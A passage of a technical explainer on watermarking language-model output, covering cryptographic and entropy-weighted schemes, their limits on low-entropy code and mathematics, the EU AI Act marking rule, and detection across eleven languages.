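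Their main scheme needs only one answer. It works on binary digits, so it first converts each token into a string of bits. With the 100,277 tokens that GPT-4 used in 2023, this takes 17 bits per token. The software then proceeds as follows:

1. It samples normally and adds up the surprise of each bit until the total reaches λ.
2. It stores everything written so far as the seed, r.
3. For each later bit, it computes a number between 0 and 1 from the key, r and the bit's position. It writes 1 if the number is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

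A seed with λ bits of surprise has a probability of at most 2 to the power −λ, so two answers almost never share one, even if an attacker repeats the same prompt. Gumbel-max with a window of four tokens lacks this protection because four tokens may have almost no entropy. An answer that never reaches λ bits gets no watermark. With λ = 128, a common choice in cryptography, a story from a tuned model would need about 115 tokens to reach λ bits and GPU code would need about 1,500, so many programs would end before the watermark could start.

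The detector tries every opening of the text as a possible seed and scores the bits after it. The scores work much as they do for Gumbel-max, but here the watermark raises the expected total by exactly the empirical entropy of the scored part, in nats. Since random variation again grows with the square root of the number of bits, L, the theorem requires an empirical entropy of

(4 / ln 2) × λ√L

bits. At a constant entropy per token, the required length is therefore proportional to 1 over the entropy squared, as it was for the standard Gumbel-max detector.

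Removing the first word also destroys the seed. In a second version, each completed block becomes the seed for the next, and the detector needs only one unedited stretch with twice as much entropy as in the formula. Cropping that leaves such a stretch is harmless, but changing one word in every block breaks all the seeds. A user can also break them by asking the model to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis.

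No undetectable watermark can survive every attack. If the interface lets users fix the start of an answer, they can request one token at a time, supplying all the previous ones with each request. The first token of each new answer must follow practically the original distribution, so the assembled text has no watermark. Christ and colleagues calculated that, at the prices of the time, this attack would raise the cost of 8,000 GPT-4 tokens from $0.48 to about $960. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) noted that their scheme still lacked experimental validation and that slow generation might make it impractical for ordinary use.

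### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. This redundancy normally creates visible patterns, but *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* introduced codes whose patterns only the key holder can find. To everyone else, the codewords look like random bits. The software draws a new codeword for each answer and uses its bits in place of random ones. The detector treats the text as a damaged codeword and tries to decode it.

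Low entropy causes some of the damage. Suppose the model gives a bit a 10% chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 0 there, the software writes 0. If the codeword has a 1, the software writes 1 with probability 20%. Overall, the bit is still 1 10% of the time, and it matches the codeword 60% of the time. If the less likely value has probability q, the bit matches with probability ½ + q, so a bit that was certain matches half the time, by chance.

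In the main construction, the key lists small groups of positions whose bits have an even sum in every codeword. Half of the groups pass this check in unrelated text. If every bit has the same q, a group of t positions passes with probability

½ + (2q)ᵗ / 2

before any deliberate noise or editing. With groups of three, this is 100% for q = 0.5, 56% for q = 0.25 and 50.05% for q = 0.05, so the signal almost disappears when q is small. Larger groups weaken it further, but an attacker could find very small groups by trying them all. The group size therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the codeword length. The security proof rests on learning parity with noise, the problem of recognising such patterns after random errors.

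This watermark survives random changes to any fixed share of the bits, as long as that share is below one half. But the theorem applies only if a constant fraction of the bits have some entropy. If a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, only one of their 17 bits is uncertain, the first one where they differ. The entropy per token needed to keep a fixed fraction of bits uncertain is proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A shorter encoding that puts most of the entropy in the first bit would help, but it requires knowing roughly how often the model will use each token. Replacing a word also changes several bits together, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of error.

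Golowich and Moitra's watermark survives when an adversary edits a constant fraction of the text's tokens, including by inserting and deleting them. Each symbol in their code stands for a position in a binary codeword, and its presence means that the position contains a 1. Adding or removing a symbol therefore changes the value at that position without shifting the others.

The scheme needs a large alphabet, with one symbol for every position in the binary codeword. The software maps tokens to symbols at random and tries to produce the symbol that the code requires. This usually works only if the model's choice is spread over much of the alphabet, so the average entropy per token must be at least a constant fraction of the maximum, log₂ of the vocabulary size. Golowich and Moitra argue that a condition like this is necessary, because an adversary could overwrite the uncertain tokens if they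 were a vanishing share of the text. Their argument explains why many tokens need some entropy, but not why the amount each one needs should grow with the vocabulary.

### One bit in a fraction of the tokens

In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) removed the dependence on vocabulary size for random substitutions. A secret function assigns each token a 0 or a 1. At each step, the software draws two tokens independently from the model's distribution. If their values differ, it writes the token whose value matches the next bit of a pseudorandom codeword. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random. Since the codeword looks random, the choice between the two draws looks like a fair coin flip, so the token's distribution doesn't noticeably change.

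A token with at least 1 bit of empirical entropy had a probability of at most one half. The second draw is therefore a different token at least half the time, and when the tokens differ, their values differ half the time. The software can follow the codeword in at least a quarter of cases and matches it by chance in half of the rest, which gives a match rate of at least 5/8. If a fraction δ of the tokens have at least 1 bit of empirical entropy, the error rate is at most about ½ − δ/8.

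The same function applies to a whole block so that the detector can still use it after deletions, but this makes success vary between blocks. If every token in a block is a coin flip between the same two words, the function either gives the words different values, and the text carries the whole codeword, or gives them the same value, and the text carries none of it. The theorem therefore requires a stretch of many blocks, of which the detector needs to decode only one.

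In that stretch, a constant fraction of tokens must have at least 1 bit of empirical entropy. The watermark then survives even if an adversary replaces each token with a fixed probability below one half. The adversary may choose replacements, such as synonyms, for every word in advance, but can't choose them based on context. The proof relies on a strong form of the same assumption about learning parity with noise.

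Mazor and colleagues also explain why the limit is one half. Suppose a model writes 2L tokens, each equally likely to be "Zero" or "One". At least half of all possible sequences differ from its output in no more than L places. If the watermark survived every set of up to L substitutions, the detector would have to flag all of these sequences, and would therefore flag random text at least half the time, which violates soundness. So no scheme can withstand arbitrary substitution of half the tokens when each token carries 1 bit of entropy. Random substitution has the same limit in this example, because swapping each token with probability one half produces a random sequence unrelated to the original.

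Tolerating deletions requires further assumptions. One option is to assume that mismatches with the codeword occur independently and equally often at every position. Another is to assume a code that withstands both adversarial substitutions and a large share of random deletions, which nobody has constructed for binary symbols. For arbitrary edits, Mazor and colleagues rely on a less established conjecture and require enough uncertain tokens across a constant fraction of the output. The watermark then tolerates a share of edits roughly proportional to δ⁴, which is tiny when few tokens are uncertain.

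### The conditions and real text

The table applies the two theorems of Christ and colleagues to the average entropies given earlier, with λ = 128 and 17 bits per token. The figure for code is based on the assumption that Redko and colleagues used natural logarithms.

| Text | Entropy (bits per token) | Tokens needed, simple scheme | Tokens needed, main scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, base model | 2.02 | 380 | 2.3 million |
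| Stories, after PPO or DPO | 1.12 | 690 | 7.4 million |
| Science exam answers, instruction-tuned | 0.36 | 2,200 | 73 million |
| GPU code, gpt-oss-120b | 0.084 | 9,200 | 1.3 billion |

No ordinary answer meets the main theorem's condition at this setting. Much of the required length comes from the very strict threshold. With a known seed and a looser threshold that gives a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the expected score of a tuned model's story would pass after about 270 watermarked tokens. The main scheme might therefore work on much shorter texts than its proof covers, though with weaker guarantees.

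Some codes need more entropy as the vocabulary grows, so for them the entropy matters as a share of its maximum, which is about 16.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. Stories reach 12% of the maximum with the base model and 7% after tuning, while the GPU code reaches 0.5%. The theorems allow any constant share, so none of these percentages is strictly too low, but the watermark tolerates fewer edits when the share is lower. Golowich and Moitra suggest grouping tokens to obtain a larger alphabet, but this doesn't raise the share because it multiplies the entropy and its maximum by about the same number.

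The condition of Mazor and colleagues is easier to meet. Every token that counts contributes at least 1 bit of surprise, so the fraction of tokens that count can't exceed the average entropy in bits. For the GPU code, that fraction is at most about 8%. If an adversary then replaces 10% of the tokens at random, the theorem requires a code that can correct errors in about 49.8% of its bits. Such codes exist under the assumption above, but the theorem doesn't give a concrete length for them. In the mathematical reasoning that Wang and colleagues measured, half of the tokens had almost no entropy, so at most about half can count. The average entropy of stories isn't enough to tell how many of their tokens would count.

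Real text doesn't fit the assumption that mismatches are independent and equally frequent. Tokens the model is certain of mismatch the codeword half the time, tokens with evenly split probabilities mismatch less often, and both kinds occur in clusters. Mazor and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for natural language. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) instead assumes that every run of tokens of a given length contains a minimum amount of entropy. A memorised passage or a repeated block of code can break that condition even in a text with high average entropy.

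## Watermarking code and mathematics

Most tokens in a program are forced, meaning the model had practically no choice given what came before. Forced tokens add noise to the watermark detector's score without adding signal, and a watermark that changes them can break the program.

Noise from forced tokens greatly increases the amount of text needed for detection. Suppose a tenth of a program's tokens are ties between four equally likely tokens and the rest are forced. The green-list watermark favours a random half of the vocabulary, the green tokens, at each step (γ = 0.5, δ = 2). If a detector scores only the ties, its expected score reaches the threshold for a false positive rate of one in a thousand after about 25 ties, or 250 tokens of code. A detector that scores every token needs about 2,500, because the forced tokens are green or red by chance.

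The bias can also introduce errors. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and one wrong token 0.01. With δ = 2, the probability of the wrong token rises to 2.3% on average over random green lists. In a program with 50 such tokens, the chance of getting them all right falls from 61% to 32%. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example. After "return", the model's most likely token was "sum", which was correct but on the red list. The model instead wrote "mean", which was on the green list, and the program failed.

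### Skipping forced tokens

Lee and colleagues proposed SWEET, a version of the green-list watermark that leaves low-entropy tokens alone. To generate each token, the software:

1. computes the entropy of the next-token distribution
2. samples normally if the entropy is at or below a threshold τ
3. otherwise splits the vocabulary and adds δ to the logits of the green tokens, as usual.

The detector runs the model over the finished text to recompute the entropy at each position. It then drops every token at or below τ. If T_h tokens remain and G_h of them are green, the score is

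z = (G_h − γT_h) / √(T_h γ(1 − γ))

which is the usual green-list score for a shorter text.

When Lee and colleagues raised the threshold, more programs worked, because the watermark affected fewer tokens. Detection improved at first, because the detector ignored more noise, and then got worse when too few tokens were left.

SWEET watermarks only tokens whose entropy is above a threshold, but some tokens that have to be correct are above it too. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026), a study of factual errors caused by watermarks, found that this is true of many tokens that state facts, so the watermark can still change them. The same could happen in a program when the model gives similar probabilities to a correct operator and a wrong one.

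### Weighting tokens by entropy

A threshold treats a token just above it like a four-way tie. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, proposed EWD, which leaves generation unchanged and gives each token a weight in detection. In its simplest form, the weight is

W = S − S_min

where S is the token's spike entropy and S_min is the spike entropy of a certain token (0.57 for the settings above). The score becomes

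z = (Σ_green W − γΣW) / √(γ(1 − γ)ΣW²)

The first sum covers only the green tokens, and the other two cover all tokens. The squares appear because multiplying a token's score by W multiplies its variance by W².

There is a good reason to choose these weights. If token i has an expected signal d_i and all tokens have the same amount of noise, the expected weighted score is proportional to

Σ w_i d_i / √(Σ w_i²)

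The expected detection score is largest when each token's weight is proportional to its signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved that a token is green with a probability of at least 0.88 × S, where S is the spike entropy. When the model is certain of the token, S is at its minimum, S_min, and this bound is exactly one half. The guaranteed signal is therefore proportional to S − S_min, as is the EWD weight.

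### Ten tokens, scored four ways

Suppose a model writes the line "total = sum(prices) * rate", then a line break and "return". The table gives each token an invented distribution and colour. "Tie" means the four-way tie, and "near-certain" means the distribution with one token at 0.97. The token "prices" had a probability of 0.9, and its only alternative had 0.1.

| Token | Distribution | Entropy (bits) | Colour | EWD weight |
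|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | tie | 2.00 | green | 0.272 |
| = | near-certain | 0.24 | red | 0.020 |
| sum | tie | 2.00 | green | 0.272 |
| ( | near-certain | 0.24 | green | 0.020 |
| prices | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | red | 0.059 |
| ) | near-certain | 0.24 | red | 0.020 |
| * | tie | 2.00 | green | 0.272 |
| rate | near-certain | 0.24 | red | 0.020 |
| line break | near-certain | 0.24 | green | 0.020 |
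| return | near-certain | 0.24 | green | 0.020 |

Six of the ten tokens are green, compared with an expected five, so the unweighted score is 1/√2.5, or 0.63. With an entropy threshold of 0.4 bits, SWEET keeps four tokens, three of them green, for a score of 1.00. With a threshold of 1 bit, it keeps only the three ties, all green, for a score of 1.73. EWD gives 1.59 without an entropy threshold. Ten tokens are far too few for any of these scores to come close to a usable detection threshold such as 4.

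### Continuous weights from a small model

TextSeal, Sander and colleagues' two-key version of Gumbel-max, also weights tokens continuously. The weight of token i depends on its Shannon entropy H_i compared with the lowest and highest entropies in the same text:

w_i = 0.1 + 0.9 × (H_i − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

The least uncertain token gets a weight of 0.1 and the most uncertain one gets 1. Shannon entropy is a sensible basis for these weights because the guaranteed signal of a Gumbel-max token is proportional to it. In the example above, the ties would get 1, "prices" 0.22 and the near-certain tokens 0.1. With these weights, the colours in the table give a score of 1.58, almost the same as with EWD.

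TextSeal's detector adds up the weighted Gumbel-max scores and compares the total with a gamma distribution. This distribution has the same mean (Σw) and variance (θΣw²) as the total for unwatermarked text, where θ is 0.82 with the default settings.

The detector can get the entropies from a proxy, a smaller model used in place of the one that wrote the text. Sander and colleagues compared proxies on 400-token answers by Qwen3.5-27B to everyday questions. They measured the median detection strength, −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested. Each extra point therefore means that p is ten times smaller.

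| Weights from | Median −log₁₀ p | Time per token | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 4.8 | 0.007 ms | none |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, compressed to 4 bits | 6.2 | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| Qwen3.5-27B, the original model | 8.2 | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

The small proxy gives about 40% of the improvement using a small fraction of the memory, though these answers were prose. Code has more forced tokens to discount, so good weights could help more, but it also has less signal to recover.

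### Early results on code

Lee and colleagues tested SWEET with StarCoder, an open model for programming, on Python problems from HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000 and on C++ and Java versions of HumanEval. They measured the pass rate (the share of problems for which a generated program passes the tests) and the share of watermarked programs detected when the detector flagged fewer than 5% of human-written ones. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best detection while keeping roughly 90% of the original pass rate.

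| Problems | Pass rate without watermark | Green list: pass rate | Green list: detected | SWEET: pass rate | SWEET: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |
| C++ | 29.4% | 25.9% | 60.4% | 26.2% | 81.7% |
| Java | 31.5% | 25.5% | 51.8% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

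SWEET was much easier to detect in every case except Java. EXP-EDIT, a distortion-free watermark, did no better than chance at the low temperature used for these programs, with an AUROC of 0.489 on HumanEval. AUROC is the probability that a random watermarked program scores higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is chance. At a temperature of 1, the AUROC rose to 0.733, but the pass rate fell from 33.6% to 19.3%. Most of that fall came from the temperature, since StarCoder passed only 18.3% at that setting without a watermark.

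Lu and colleagues tested three detectors on the same programs, which StarCoder had generated with an ordinary green-list watermark, so only the scoring differed. At a false positive rate of 1%, the unweighted detector detected 33% of the HumanEval programs, SWEET's detector 46% and EWD 47%. On MBPP, the figures were 12%, 41% and 57%. All three detected at least 98% of watermarked news articles, so weighting matters mainly when entropy is low.

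These results are now mostly of historical interest. StarCoder solved a third of the HumanEval problems, while Qwen3.5-27B solves nearly all of them, and more accurate models tend to produce lower-entropy output.

### Rewriting programs with newer models

Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tested how watermarking changes as models improve. They had a model rewrite existing HumanEval and MBPP solutions with a Gumbel-max watermark. The 1,138 programs were about 20 to 500 tokens long. The table shows how many rewritten programs still passed their tests and how many of those the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

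| Model | Passed, T = 1.0 | Detected | Passed, T = 1.4 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The largest model kept nearly all the programs working, but the detector identified almost none of them as watermarked, even at a high temperature. The median −log₁₀ p for working programs was between 0.37 and 0.44, compared with about 0.30 expected for unwatermarked text. The 8-billion-parameter model produced a stronger watermark signal but broke more than a quarter of the programs at a temperature of 1.4.

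Detection rates that include broken programs are misleading. The detector flagged 72% of all programs the smallest model wrote at the highest temperature, but only 29% of those that worked. Fernandez and colleagues explain that failed programs often degenerate into repeated text, which inflates the rate.

A model has less choice when it rewrites a program than when it writes a new one, because it can copy most of the original and has to preserve what the program does. A watermark may therefore be easier to detect in new code than in rewritten code. Gumbel-max gave the best trade-off between watermark strength and pass rate of all the methods tested with the 8-billion-parameter model. The pass rates of SWEET and the green list fell more steeply as their watermarks became stronger.

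TextSeal's results show that a small omission can make a program fail. With the watermark, the share of HumanEval problems that Qwen3.5-27B solved fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at a temperature of 0.6, and from 98.2% to 94.5% at a temperature of 1.0. Each drop is about six of the 164 problems. On MBPP, the loss was one point or less. Sander and colleagues report that every HumanEval program that failed only with the watermark used an annotation such as "List[...]" without importing "List".

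On average over keys, a distortion-free watermark shouldn't make missing imports more common. But the same few tokens often come just before a program, and with the same key, those tokens always produce the same pseudorandom numbers. If those numbers favour starting with "def" over starting with "from", the model may leave out the import in many programs. Sander and colleagues also found that changing the random seed or the key moved benchmark scores by as much as the watermark did, which would fit this explanation.

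### Other ways to use the free tokens

Splitting the vocabulary at random makes a watermark weaker than it could be where code does offer a choice of tokens. Two equally likely tokens have the same colour half the time, and then the bias has no effect. With a bias of δ = 2, the model picks a green token 69% of the time on average, but it would do so 88% of the time if the two tokens always had different colours. This would double the excess over the 50% expected without a watermark, so a detector would need a quarter as many such tokens.

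*WaterMod* (2025) does this by ranking tokens by probability and putting odd and even ranks on different lists. *SSG* (2026) also balances the two lists according to the model's logits. The disadvantage is that the detector needs the model's probabilities to recreate the lists. A fixed bias would also do more harm to forced tokens. In the earlier example, the chance of writing the wrong token would be 3.5% instead of 2.3%. *WaterMod* therefore makes the choice of green list depend on entropy.

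Other designs change the threshold or the sampling rule. *CATMark* (2025) replaces SWEET's fixed threshold with one that adapts to the context. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) use ideas from coding theory to design watermarks for almost deterministic predictions. They report high detection accuracy with little loss of quality.

### Mathematical reasoning

Mathematical reasoning also has many forced tokens, but it is usually much longer than the code for a single function. In Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition problems, a fifth of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672 nats. If those tokens had exactly 0.672 nats each and the others had none, then by the earlier Gumbel-max formula an unweighted detector would need about 1,300 tokens, and one that scored only the high-entropy tokens would need about 250. Reasoning models often write more than 1,300 tokens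 for a single problem.

Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning write solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, then measured watermark detection on them. The solutions they kept averaged several thousand characters. The mean −log₁₀ p was 14.9 for Gumbel-max, 14.4 for SynthID-Text and 33.2 for TextSeal. Only TextSeal's score used entropy weights. These weights probably account for most of its lead, because its two keys should make the signal per token slightly weaker than with Gumbel-max.

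Sander and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong answers, unfinished reasoning or a long passage that occurred three or more times. They kept 48.0% of the unwatermarked solutions, 48.2% with SynthID-Text, 47.0% with TextSeal and 39.8% with Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max tends to get stuck repeating text, which may explain its lower figure.

TextSeal did not reduce accuracy on mathematics. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 72.3% with the watermark and 71.7% without it across AIME, MATH and GSM8K (school-level word problems). At a temperature of 1.0, it averaged 70.4% with the watermark and 70.1% without it. Unlike a missing import, which stops a program from running, an unlucky choice of words in a proof rarely matters.

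*SimpleMark* (2026) hides a message of 3 or 8 bits in the text instead of a yes-or-no signal. It limits how far each next-token distribution may change and also caps the strength of the bias it applies. In reasoning texts, roughly 91% of tokens reached the cap on the bias, probably because most had too little entropy to use up the permitted change in distribution. The paper reports no loss of performance on GSM8K, AIME 2024, a set of science questions and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. However, the test used one answer per problem, and each of the 30 AIME problems changes the score by 3.3 points, so it could easily have missed a small loss.

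### What the detector needs to know

A detector that uses entropy needs the text, the key and an estimate of how uncertain the model was at each step. That uncertainty depends on the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks for a function named "is_not_prime", the model will almost certainly use that name, but without the prompt the name looks like a free choice.

Lu and colleagues measured this on MBPP by replacing each prompt with a generic request for a solution. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of watermarked programs found with the share of flagged programs that have a watermark, at a false positive rate of 5%. EWD fell from 0.830 to 0.600 and SWEET from 0.765 to 0.580, while the unweighted detector stayed at 0.498, so both methods lost about 70% of their advantage over it. Lu and colleagues note that the prompt is sometimes available, for instance when a teacher checks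 answers to a programming assignment.

When Lee and colleagues generated programs with LLaMA2-13B but computed the entropies with LLaMA2-7B, detection hardly got worse. However, the two models had the same training data, so an unrelated model might work less well.

Poor entropy estimates make the detector miss more watermarked texts, but they shouldn't produce more false positives. In unwatermarked text, the weights don't depend on the key, so even badly chosen weights cannot favour high-scoring tokens. Sander and colleagues checked this on a million Wikipedia passages with weights from the small proxy, and the false positive rate never exceeded the intended level.

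Concentrating the watermark on free tokens also makes it easier to locate. Many of the free tokens in code are names, which anyone can change without affecting how the program runs. When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in 273 MBPP programs, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8.

### Short functions

No weighting of tokens can make a watermark reliably detectable in a text with too few free tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, N tokens are all green by chance with probability 1 in 2ᴺ. A detector that scores only free tokens therefore needs at least ten of them for a false positive rate of 0.1%, even if the watermark makes every one green.

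Many functions contain few high-entropy tokens. Human solutions to the problems in HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000 average only 57 tokens, according to Lee and colleagues. In the distribution that Lu and colleagues fitted to watermarked code, about 12% of tokens were above SWEET's entropy threshold, which would leave about seven in an average solution. If half the vocabulary is green, all seven would be green by chance in one of every 128 unwatermarked programs. A smaller green list would make this rarer, but the model would more often have no suitable green token.

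Watermarks are easier to detect in longer programs. When StarCoder wrote whole classes instead of single functions, SWEET detected 92% of them at a false positive rate below 5%. Tests on long passages of code can therefore overstate how well a method works on short functions. *Signature filtering* (2026), for example, evaluates a detection method on 200-token passages, more than three times the length of an average solution.

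Even 200 tokens may not be enough to detect the watermark reliably. Lu and colleagues calculated that, at a false positive rate of 2.3%, the unweighted detector would miss the watermark in 84% of texts of that length with the same distribution of entropy. SWEET's detector would miss it in 42% and EWD in 33%.

### The European Union's marking rule

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a way that machines can detect. This obligation took effect on 2 August 2026, or on 2 December for systems that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out voluntary measures for meeting it. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026.

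Under the code of practice, providers must put an imperceptible watermark in AI-generated content, but "very short text" is exempt. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's commentary, takes "very short" to mean under 200 tokens. Free-form text over 200 tokens needs a watermark, even if detection may be less reliable than in much longer text. Providers may also restrict access to a text detector to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists and researchers, because its results could mislead the public.

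The measures on marking and detection contain no separate rule for software code. The European Commission's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), listed the marking of code and very short text as open questions. The final measures on marking make an explicit exception for short text but not for code.

A limit in tokens is much easier to meet for some kinds of text than for others. By the Gumbel-max formula, detecting 95% of texts at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes about 90 tokens for a story from an instruction-tuned model, well under the limit, but about 16,000 for the GPU code that gpt-oss-120b wrote. The AI Act requires marking to be effective only as far as is technically feasible, given the limitations of each type of content. A provider could argue that the low entropy of code is one of those limitations.

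## Watermark detection in different languages

Two hundred tokens hold less content in some languages than in others, because tokenizers cut some languages into smaller pieces. The Gumbel-max watermark shows how this affects detection. It raises the expected total score by at least 0.645 times the text's total entropy H, in nats, while the standard deviation of an unwatermarked text's score is √T, where T is the number of tokens. The expected z-score is therefore

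z ≥ 0.645 × H / √T

Suppose a text has 100 nats of entropy. If the tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, the bound is 4.56, and if it splits it into 400, the bound is 3.22. The extra tokens add random variation to the score but no entropy, so doubling the number of tokens divides the bound by √2. By the normal approximation, the chance that an unwatermarked text would score at least as high as the bound rises from about 1 in 400,000 to about 1 in 1,600. The text would need twice as much content to bring the bound back to 4.56.

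The exact loss depends on how the entropy is divided between tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits a single token, chosen from four equally likely options, into two tokens. If the first token decides among all four options and the second is forced, the signal falls by a factor of 1.41, but a detector that skips forced tokens avoids this loss. If each token is a choice between two equally likely options, the signal falls by a factor of 1.53, and there are no forced tokens to skip.

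Many experiments cut all texts at the same number of tokens, which puts languages that are split into more tokens at a further disadvantage. In the example, 200 tokens from the second tokenizer cover only half of the text and half of its entropy, so the bound is 2.28 instead of 4.56.

### Six watermarks in eleven languages

The widest test so far comes from Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*. They covered English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and compared six watermarks:

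- the green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues
- Unigram, which keeps the same green list at every step
- XSIR, which builds its green list from groups of words with similar meanings in different languages
- SynthID-Text
- EXP-EDIT, a distortion-free method based on the same selection rule as Gumbel-max
- DiPmark, a distortion-free method that reweights tokens according to a keyed shuffle of the vocabulary

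The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-NeMo-12B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. The base models continued sentences from FLORES+, which has the same sentences in every language. The instruction-tuned models answered prompts from Aya, which native speakers wrote separately in each language. For each combination of language, watermark and model version, the researchers compared 500 watermarked texts with 500 unwatermarked ones from the same prompts. The texts were at most 200 tokens long, and the temperature was 0.7.

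The detection threshold was set in two ways. A shared threshold flags 1% of the pooled unwatermarked texts from all eleven languages. A per-language threshold flags 1% of the unwatermarked texts in that language. The table gives averages over the three models and eleven languages.

| Watermark | Base: shared threshold | Base: per-language | Base: AUROC | Tuned: shared threshold | Tuned: per-language | Tuned: AUROC |
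|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 98% | 98% | 0.997 | 57% | 59% | 0.940 |
| Unigram | 59% | 91% | 0.992 | 30% | 41% | 0.901 |
| XSIR | 59% | 82% | 0.981 | 13% | 24% | 0.831 |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 82% | 81% | 0.977 |
| EXP-EDIT | 100% | 100% | 0.999 | 43% | 45% | 0.793 |
| DiPmark | 96% | 96% | 0.994 | 39% | 40% | 0.887 |

With base models, four of the six watermarks worked well in every language. Their lowest detection rate was 79.8%, for DiPmark in Turkish with Qwen. With tuned models, detection fell for every watermark, and the language with the lowest rate varied by watermark and model. SynthID-Text did worst in French with Mistral (78.2%), in Vietnamese with Gemma (42.2%) and in Hindi with Qwen (79.2%). EXP-EDIT did worst in English with Mistral (23.8%). Good detection in English is therefore weak evidence of good detection in other languages.

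Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the gaps follow language families. Differences between families made up 88% to 89% of the measured inequality in detection, compared with about 70% when they assigned the languages to families at random. The random figure is high because six of the eight families have only one language in the sample. The result therefore depends on similarity within the other two families, Germanic with two languages and Romance with three. When the researchers compared only those two families, differences between them made up 24% of the inequality for tuned models, about what chance would give. At least for tuned models, the evidence fits the simpler description that the five western European languages behaved alike.

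### Lost signal or misplaced threshold

A detector can miss a watermark because the signal is weak or because the threshold is badly set. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a high AUROC together with a very low detection rate suggests that the threshold is the problem.

The clearest case is Unigram with the base version of Gemma. The shared threshold caught none of the watermarked texts in any language, even though the average AUROC was 0.986. Some unwatermarked outputs had drifted out of the prompted language and scored extremely high, which raised the threshold to 14.14. Without the texts in the wrong language, the threshold was 4.53 and the detector caught 98.7% of watermarked texts. Separate thresholds for each language fixed detection in only nine of the eleven languages. Detection stayed at zero in Hindi and Vietnamese, presumably because their calibration texts included enough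 high-scoring outputs to keep the thresholds too high.

With XSIR on the base version of Qwen, unwatermarked text scored higher in some languages than in others, so the shared threshold caught 21.5% of watermarked texts while per-language thresholds caught 79.4%. Removing the texts in the wrong language did not help.

Nemecek and colleagues' figures suggest that misplaced thresholds did not cause most of the drop with tuned models. If they had, per-language thresholds should undo most of it, but for the green list, SynthID-Text, EXP-EDIT and DiPmark, these never raised the average detection rate by more than 3.4 percentage points with any model. AUROC also fell, which a misplaced threshold cannot cause. Nemecek and colleagues describe this drop, too, as "mostly a calibration problem" because the AUROC remained above 0.5 for all but one combination, but an AUROC above 0.5 shows only that some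 signal is left. The green list with tuned Gemma had an AUROC of 0.90, and even per-language thresholds caught only 41% of its texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

Misplaced thresholds explain part of the drop for Unigram and XSIR, but the other four watermarks lost most of the signal they had with base models.

### What predicts detection

To find out why languages differ, Nemecek and colleagues tested how well individual measurements predicted the detection rate across the 33 combinations of language and model. The measurements included fertility (tokens per sentence), the surprise of the unwatermarked text under a separate model (XGLM-7.5B), and language adherence (the share of unwatermarked outputs that stayed in the prompted language). The table shows how much of the variation in detection each one explained for base models.

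| Watermark | Fertility | Surprise | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2% | 7% | 60% |
| Unigram | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| XSIR | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| SynthID-Text | 1% | 6% | 42% |
| EXP-EDIT | 83% | 26% | 0% |
| DiPmark | 24% | 16% | 46% |

For three watermarks, adherence predicted detection far better than surprise did. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that a model that is weak in a language drifts out of it and then has less usable choice. There is some support for this, since excluding texts in the wrong language raised the green list's detection rate with Qwen from 96.5% to 98.7%, which cut the miss rate by more than half.

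The regressions are still a poor test of whether entropy matters. They measure how well XGLM predicts a text, not the entropy of the model that wrote it, and XGLM may predict a text poorly even if Qwen had low entropy when writing it. There was also little variation to explain, since SynthID-Text detected at least 99% of the texts in every language. A single outlier can dominate such a regression, and Qwen in Turkish was one. Its adherence was 57%, while most combinations were above 87%. Turkish was also Qwen's worst language for the green list, SynthID-Text and DiPmark.

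With tuned models, detection rates differed widely between languages, but almost nothing predicted the differences. The only significant predictor was adherence, which explained 29% of the variation for XSIR. Excluding texts in the wrong language barely changed most of the rates, so drift into other languages cannot account for the drop.

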